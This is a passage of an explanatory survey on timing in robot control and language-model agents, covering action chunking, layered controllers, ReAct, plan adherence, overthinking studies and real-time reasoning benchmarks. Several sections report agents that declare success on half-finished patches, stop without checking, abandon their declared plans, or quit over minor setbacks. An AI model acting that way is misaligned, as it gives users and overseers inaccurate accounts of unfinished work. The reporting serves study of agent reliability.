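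In one of their illustrations, a chunk has 16 movements and the delay lasts for four. The software assigns a weight to each movement of the old chunk, which determines how closely the new chunk has to match it. The first four have a weight of 1, because the robot is certain to make them. The next seven are still only plans, so their weights fall steadily. The last five are new, and their weight is 0. For the movements in between, the formula is

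W = c(e^c − 1)/(e − 1)

where c falls in equal steps from 7/8 for the first of the seven to 1/8 for the last. The weights therefore drop from about 0.71 to 0.01. The arm stays on the side of the bottle it has already chosen unless the new image gives it a strong reason to change, and it can adjust later movements more freely than earlier ones.

The researchers tested the method on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including striking a match to light a candle, plugging in a network cable, folding laundry and making a bed. They ran 480 trials, which took 28 hours of robot time, and added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds to imitate larger models or distant computers. They measured throughput, the share of a task that the robot completed divided by the time it took. Real-time chunking had the highest throughput at every delay and did not get worse as the delay grew, while the method with pauses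 got steadily worse. Two versions that averaged overlapping chunks could not run with either added delay, because the arms shook so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

Leaving out the pauses accounted for only some of the advantage. Even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, the robot finished tasks sooner with real-time chunking, apparently because it made fewer mistakes. The advantage was especially clear in the match task, the only one the robot could not retry.

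These tests show that a robot can tolerate slow computation, but not that it can respond quickly to surprises, because pillows and shirts don't move on their own. With the longest delay, new images cannot change the robot's next 16 or so movements, which take about a third of a second. Black and colleagues did test throwing, catching and balancing in a simulator, with random errors added to the movements. Real-time chunking again tolerated delay better than the alternatives, and it performed better the more often it replanned.

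### Successors in 2025 and 2026

In the robot tests, inpainting lengthened each computation from 76 to 97 milliseconds. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, removed this overhead by simulating the delay during training, so that the network learns to continue from movements that are already fixed. In simulation, this version did better than inpainting at longer delays. On real robots that built boxes and made espresso, it was as fast and successful as inpainting and needed less computing. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also moves the correction into training to avoid the overhead.

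*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares both versions of real-time chunking with two other methods in simulation. On fast tasks with chunks of 16 or 30 movements, the training version overtook the original at the longest delays if it had been trained on a wide enough range of delays. With chunks of 50 movements and a different model, both versions got substantially worse as the delay grew. A2C2, which uses a small extra network to correct each movement based on the latest observation, was the most reliable method in that setting. So the original's resistance to delay on Black and colleagues' robot does not carry over to every model and task.

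In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (September 2026), a fast part also receives the latest observation. The large network prepares several possible chunks ahead of time. Just before the robot needs one, a fast step uses that observation to edit the candidates and select the most promising. As in ATLANTIS, a faster part makes the final choice, guided by the slow part. The robot may still be badly prepared for an event that none of the candidates comes close to allowing for.

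### When the layers work against each other

When a fast controller handles obstacles on its own, the planner can miss problems that affect the rest of the plan. Gat counted it as a strength that the simulated rover's detour was invisible to the planner, which could work with a simple picture of the terrain. But suppose a rover has fuel for 120 metres and the planner chooses a 100-metre errand. If the controller makes three detours that each add ten metres, the rover needs fuel for 130 metres. It runs out, even though the controller had reached every target until then and had no failure to report. Gat's planner took fuel into account and could send the rover home early. A planner that counts only completed steps would not detect the shortage until too late. A controller should therefore report how much time and fuel each step took, as well as whether it worked.

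Sometimes no behaviour reports a failure because none has clearly failed. In the first event of the 1993 contest, Alfred had to leave a furnished room through one of three doors without knowing which was open. The sequencer aimed the robot at one door and, if the robot was not out within a time limit, tried the next. A time limit is a crude test, but it can detect that a robot is stuck even when every behaviour is running normally, as can happen in an alcove.

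The slow layer can also leave the fast one with an outdated goal. If the planner crashes or loses its network connection, the controller may continue towards the last target it received. Brooks's subsumption robots avoided this because a higher layer's commands lapsed unless it kept repeating them. A designer could likewise give every target an expiry time, after which the robot slows down or stops. The expiry time has to match the planner's speed. If the planner needs two seconds and targets expire after one, the robot will slow down or stop between plans.

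### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Nobody can examine a network with billions of parameters and work out what it will do in every situation, but engineers can add a second controller that takes over in an emergency and is simple enough to check. Alfred had an informal version of this, a short list of rules that was always running. If the robot hit something while driving forwards, it backed up slowly for a few seconds. If an obstacle was very close, it stopped, and if one was a little further off, it slowed down. Otherwise it gradually sped up.

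By design, one reading of an obstacle was enough to slow Alfred down, but the robot sped up again only after a series of clear readings. If reflections make the sonar miss an obstacle half the time, and the misses are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is only about 3%. Alfred therefore slowed down reliably in cluttered places, even with poor sensors.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, makes the idea more rigorous. A complex controller normally runs the machine, with a simple one as backup. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety, and switches to it before that becomes impossible. If engineers can prove that the monitor and the backup work, they don't have to prove anything about the complex controller. The proof covers only the hazards included in its assumptions, and the safety guarantee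 fails if the sensors don't detect the danger.

The main drawback is too much caution. Suppose a robot brakes at one metre per second squared, needs 0.2 seconds to start braking, and reliably detects things up to one metre away. If obstacles stand still, it can safely drive at up to about 1.2 metres per second. If the monitor has to allow for a person walking straight at the robot at 1.5 metres per second, and the robot must stop before she reaches it, the limit falls to about 0.37 metres per second. A sensor that reaches three metres would raise the limit back to about 1.2. But in a busy café someone is nearly always closer than that, so the simple controller would keep taking over and the robot would hardly move.

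An emergency controller also needs a safe action to fall back on. Stopping works for a slow robot on wheels, but a walking robot that freezes mid-step falls over. Even Alfred, which detected collisions from the strain on its motors, had to back away after one, because stopping would have kept it pressed against the obstacle.

A robot with two controllers also needs a rule for which one controls the brakes. Uber's test car in Tempe had no such rule. An override should notify the planner whenever it acts. Otherwise the planner may keep sending the robot back to the place where the override just stopped it.

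## How language-model agents divide their time between thinking and acting

A robot with separate programs for planning and control can plan while it moves. Most language-model agents use one model for both, so the model receives no new observations while it reasons. Their builders have to decide how much the model should reason before each action and whether it should write a whole plan first.

### Thinking between actions

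One of the most common designs comes from *ReAct* (2022), whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". It enlarges the set of things the agent can do at each step:

Â = A ∪ L

A is the set of actions that affect the world, L is everything the model can write in ordinary language, and Â contains both. Writing a thought therefore counts as an action, but it changes only the text that the model reads at its next step. An agent fixing a bug might write that the error probably comes from the date function, open and read the file containing that function, and then write its next thought.

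This is closed-loop control, but it can still fail. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* warns that such an agent can keep repeating a failed action, like the robot stuck in an alcove. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the design myopic because nothing in it requires a plan beyond the next step. The guide adds that the model must process the entire history at every step, which is expensive. If each step adds 500 tokens, the model reads a total of 410,000 tokens over 40 steps and about 1.6 million, nearly four times as many, over 80.

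It is also unclear how much the written thoughts help. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined ReAct on tasks including ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. Success depended mainly on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, not on alternating thoughts with actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect the results. Newer models trained to reason may depend less on such examples.

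### Writing the plan first

The main alternative to ReAct, in which an agent reasons at every step, is to write a complete plan and then carry it out. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, planning once takes less computation, and a cheaper model can carry out the plan. A fixed plan also gives some protection against injected instructions. But if an early step fails, the rest of the plan may be useless, and making a new one takes time. The guide therefore suggests planning the main steps in advance and using ReAct within each.

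A written plan helps only if the agent follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do, using Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4 on web browsing, programming and simulated housework. In one version of the test, the model wrote a plan and then worked through the task in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in its prompt. A program checked whether the agent carried out the planned steps in order, allowing for extra actions in between.

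On three of the four benchmarks, the agents kept to their plans in only 12% to 45% of runs. They were less likely to follow longer plans. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4 followed about half of its plans with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none with more than seven.

Leaving a plan can be sensible if the agent discovers something new. But when Oota and colleagues used software to enforce the plan's structure, the agents succeeded at 92% of the ALFWorld tasks instead of 48%, and at 44% of the programming tasks instead of 36%. The ALFWorld result may not carry over to real housework. The most successful method on ALFWorld carried out several candidate plans separately and then had a judge choose the best outcome, but a real robot cannot undo a mistake such as breaking a cup before it tries another plan.

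### Thinking instead of checking

Agents can also overthink, which Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) define in *The Danger of Overthinking* as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use outside feedback. They studied 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that an agent has to fix by reading code, editing it and running tests. The paper gives the number of runs as 4,018 in one place and 3,908 in another.

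"The Danger of Overthinking" describes three patterns. In "analysis paralysis", the agent writes increasingly elaborate plans but hardly acts on them. In "rogue actions", it responds to an error by issuing several commands at once, each of which depends on the previous one having worked. If each command has an 80% chance of working, a chain of five works only 33% of the time. In "premature disengagement", the agent predicts that it will succeed or fail and stops without checking. The Vending-Bench agent made a similar mistake when it closed its business over a late delivery.

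Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each run from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without information about whether the bug had been fixed. Models trained for long reasoning averaged 3.5 and the others 2.2. Models with higher scores fixed a smaller share of bugs, with a drop of about 8 percentage points per additional point among the reasoning models and 16 among the others.

The overthinking score helped save money. OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of the tasks for $1,400 at high reasoning effort, and 21.0% for $400 at low effort. When Cuadron and colleagues ran the low-effort version twice and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3% for $800. Choosing among three runs solved 30.3% for $1,200, slightly more than the high-effort version and for $200 less.

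### What the overthinking score measures

The "overthinking" score measures how far an agent has detached itself from feedback rather than how long it thinks, so the name is misleading. An agent can reason for a long time and still get a low score if it then runs a test, but an agent that gives up after reasoning briefly gets a 10. The low-effort version of o1 even scored higher than the high-effort version (2.8 against 2.4).

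The overthinking score also partly measures failure. Under the judge's instructions, an agent that finishes without applying its fix scores 10, and such a run can hardly succeed. An agent that keeps trying the same failed fix scores 0, provided it waits for the result each time, so ReAct's typical fault counts as ideal behaviour. Some of the correlation between overthinking and failure therefore follows from the scoring rules. Smaller models also tended to overthink more, so a lack of ability could explain both their scores and their failures. Four experts largely agreed with the judge's scores, but they checked only 20 runs.

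The experiment with repeated runs is stronger evidence because it compares attempts by the same model at the same tasks. Choosing at random between two low-effort runs would solve about 21% of the tasks, so the score does identify better runs. This doesn't prove that overthinking caused the other runs to fail, since a judge that picked the more competent-looking run might have done just as well. The $800 covers the two runs but not the judge's work.

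Changing the interface had a much larger effect. With function calling, a built-in format for giving commands to tools, o1 solved 47.7% of the tasks instead of 29.1%, and its average overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. Some of the "rogue actions" may therefore have come from the awkward command format the model had to use. Cuadron and colleagues are cautious about this explanation, because function calling raised o1's score on another benchmark only from 36% to 41%.

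*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that a substantial share of apparent solutions on SWE-bench reflect weak tests or leaked training data. An agent that remembers a fix from training can succeed without checking anything, which would make overthinking look less harmful than it is. These flaws cast more doubt on the absolute success rates than on the comparison between versions of o1, because those versions faced the same tests.

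The models in the study are also old, so its figures are a poor guide to the agents of 2026. At least one of the patterns seems to have persisted in newer models. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues still listed "declaring victory on a half-finished patch" among the failures of frontier models on long tasks, but they gave no rate to compare with the earlier one. The 2026 models that Oota and colleagues tested often failed in a different way, by abandoning their plans and reacting to the latest observation.

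### Games that don't wait

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a test in which the world keeps changing while the agent thinks. A software bug, by contrast, stays the same. The test consists of three games. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic. In Snake, it steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears. In Overcooked, it prepares soup with a partner controlled by a separate program.

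The games measure time in tokens, so the results don't depend on the speed of the computer. The game advances one step each time the agent generates a fixed number of tokens. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the game uses a default. In Freeway and Snake, the default is to keep moving in the same direction, which may be fatal. In Overcooked, it is to stand still, which only wastes time.

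The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length and then outputs a series of moves. A third system, AgileThinker, ran both models at once.

With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. The next table shows how the agents performed at medium difficulty when they had less time, averaged over the three games.

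| Tokens per step | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent's score collapsed when the time per step was cut from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens. A planner that does well in testing can therefore fail almost completely if its environment changes twice as fast.

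Cutting R1's reasoning short at the time limit did not solve this, because the model usually had no usable move by then. Wen and colleagues also had R1 write a small program that chose each move from the current state of the game, much like one of Schoppers's universal plans. With 16,000 tokens per step, this approach scored 0.96 in Freeway, which a simple search can solve, but only 0.23 in Snake.

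### A fast model that reads a slow model's notes

In AgileThinker, a slow model reasons continuously about the game as it was when the reasoning began. Near the end of each step, a fast model receives the current state of the game and the slow model's reasoning so far, even if it is unfinished, and then chooses the move.

In one Snake game, eating the nearest food will leave the snake trapped. The reactive agent goes straight for this food at the third step and crashes three steps later. The planning agent correctly works out that the food is a trap and that there is time to eat it later, but its plan is based on the snake's position at the first step. The snake keeps moving left by default while the agent reasons, so the agent carries out its plan from the wrong position and the snake hits a wall. In AgileThinker, the fast model has both the slow model's warning and the snake's current position,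 so it moves the snake up towards safer food.

Combining the models doesn't always help. In medium-difficulty Snake, the reactive agent did better than AgileThinker at 4,000 tokens per step (0.48 against 0.42), and the planning agent did better at 32,000 (0.96 against 0.83). When Wen and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek-V3.2 on hard games, the reactive agent was slightly ahead in two of the three games at 4,000 tokens. With so few tokens, the slow model may have hardly begun to reason, which would make its advice of little use.

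AgileThinker also uses more computing power because it runs two models at the same time, but this explains little of its advantage. When the two models had to take turns and share the computing power of one, the system still beat both single agents in all three games.

The evidence comes from three simple games and mostly from DeepSeek's models. Wen and colleagues could not run the full system on models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose developer hides the model's reasoning, so they used Freeway to test a version in which the fast model read only the slow model's final answer. This version helped somewhat at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens per step, but with more time it did no better than planning alone.

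### Training an agent to choose when to plan

AgileThinker plans all the time. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, instead trained a single model to decide at each step whether to write a new plan or continue with the old one. They divide the cost of planning into three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The drawbacks of planning are the computing used to write the plan, the delay, and the harm done by changing course too often. An agent should plan when the expected improvement outweighs all three combined. This resembles Russell and Wefald's rule for deciding whether to think further, but adds the harm from changing course.

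The main experiments used Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive. Crafter pauses while the agent thinks, so if frequent planning lowers the score, the delay cannot be the reason.

| Model | When it planned | Reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no extra training | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
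| Llama 3.3 70B, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the game | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the game | When it chose to | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Planning at every step used 69 times as many tokens as never planning and earned almost the same reward. In a second game, the agent had to navigate a network of points that it could only partly observe. Agents that planned at every step went back to the point they had just left more often than the others did, rather like the robot that kept switching a lamp on and off. They also succeeded less often than agents that planned at moderate intervals.

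Telling the model to plan only when necessary did not work, because it tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained the smaller model in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games by the larger model, which planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then improved by trial and error. Without the first stage, an agent that could choose when to plan scored 0.210, below the 0.274 of one that never planned.

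The trained agent did slightly better than the much larger model while writing 85% fewer tokens, but the larger model had not trained on the game, so the fairer comparison is with the small model that trained without plans, which scored 0.298. The trained agent still completed only 20% of its plans within 15 steps. It replaced another 41% for reasons that a judge model rated as good.

When the researchers penalised long plans in training, the agent planned less but scored about as well. It may have learned to react well in situations where it once needed a plan, like Labiosa and Hanna's chooser, which stopped planning once its reactive networks had improved enough. Written plans were still useful because a person could replace them with their own. With a person's plans, the agent collected diamonds and completed the game, which it had never done alone.

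### Checking a plan before keeping to it

*When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, which uses separate components for reacting and planning. A small neural network reacts to each situation while a language model with two billion parameters works on a plan in the background. A simulator then tests whether the plan is possible, safe and complete. Once a plan passes, the agent follows it and ignores the reactive network. If something knocks the agent off course, the language model guides it back to a point on the plan.

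PACT also estimates how uncertain the reactive network is by running it several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers differ. If they differ a lot, the agent waits for the plan, but only up to a time limit. After that, the reactive network takes over again.

Gavenski and colleagues tested PACT on FrozenLake, in which an agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. On the slippery map, the agent sometimes slides in an unintended direction. The table gives average rewards, where an average of 1 means that the agent always reached the goal. SayCan is an earlier method in which a language model advises on one action at a time.

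| Map | PACT | Reactive network alone | Language model alone | SayCan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 6 by 6, slippery | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 8 by 8 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

On the slippery map, PACT and SayCan used the language model for nearly the same share of steps, 58% and 60%, but PACT did much better. Gavenski and colleagues attribute this to PACT's commitment to its plans. But PACT also checks its plans in a simulator, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of keeping to a plan from the effect of rejecting bad ones.

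The test is also very easy for a planner. The researchers wrote the simulator by hand, and an ordinary search program could use it to find a safe route across the 64 squares almost instantly. The holes never move, so waiting for a plan is safe, and a checked plan stays valid unless the agent slips. A car on a road could hit someone if it waited for a plan or ignored its reactions.

### What faster models change

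The "real-time" games were very slow by human standards. When Wen and colleagues ran them in wall-clock time, DeepSeek took about 0.047 seconds per token, so they advanced the games one step every six minutes to allow 8,000 tokens of reasoning. The model would have to be about 380 times faster to do that much reasoning in one second.

A faster model would do much better at a fixed task. A model that is eight times faster can write 32,000 tokens in the time it used to take to write 4,000, and in the medium-difficulty games this difference raised the planning agent's score from 0.05 to 0.92. For games at that speed and difficulty, the trade-off would nearly disappear.

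But developers may use the extra speed for longer reasoning. At the illustrative rates used earlier for the coffee robot, a plan that takes 10 seconds to make has a 61% chance of still being accurate when it is ready. If the robot's computer becomes ten times faster, planning takes one second and the chance rises to 95%. If the developer then has the robot reason ten times as much, the plan may be better, but the chance falls back to 61%. Developers may also give faster agents jobs in which the world changes faster.

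Faster thinking also doesn't remove the harm from changing plans too often. In Crafter, thinking took no game time, and agents that planned at every step still did worse than agents that planned at every fourth step.

Faster thinking can make checking take up a larger share of an agent's time. Suppose a coding agent thinks for 100 seconds before each change and then runs tests for 60 seconds. Skipping the tests would save 38% of its time. If a faster model thinks for one second, skipping them would save 98%. A developer who wants quick results then has a stronger reason to let the agent rely on its own prediction that the change will work, even though the faster model has no more information about whether it will.
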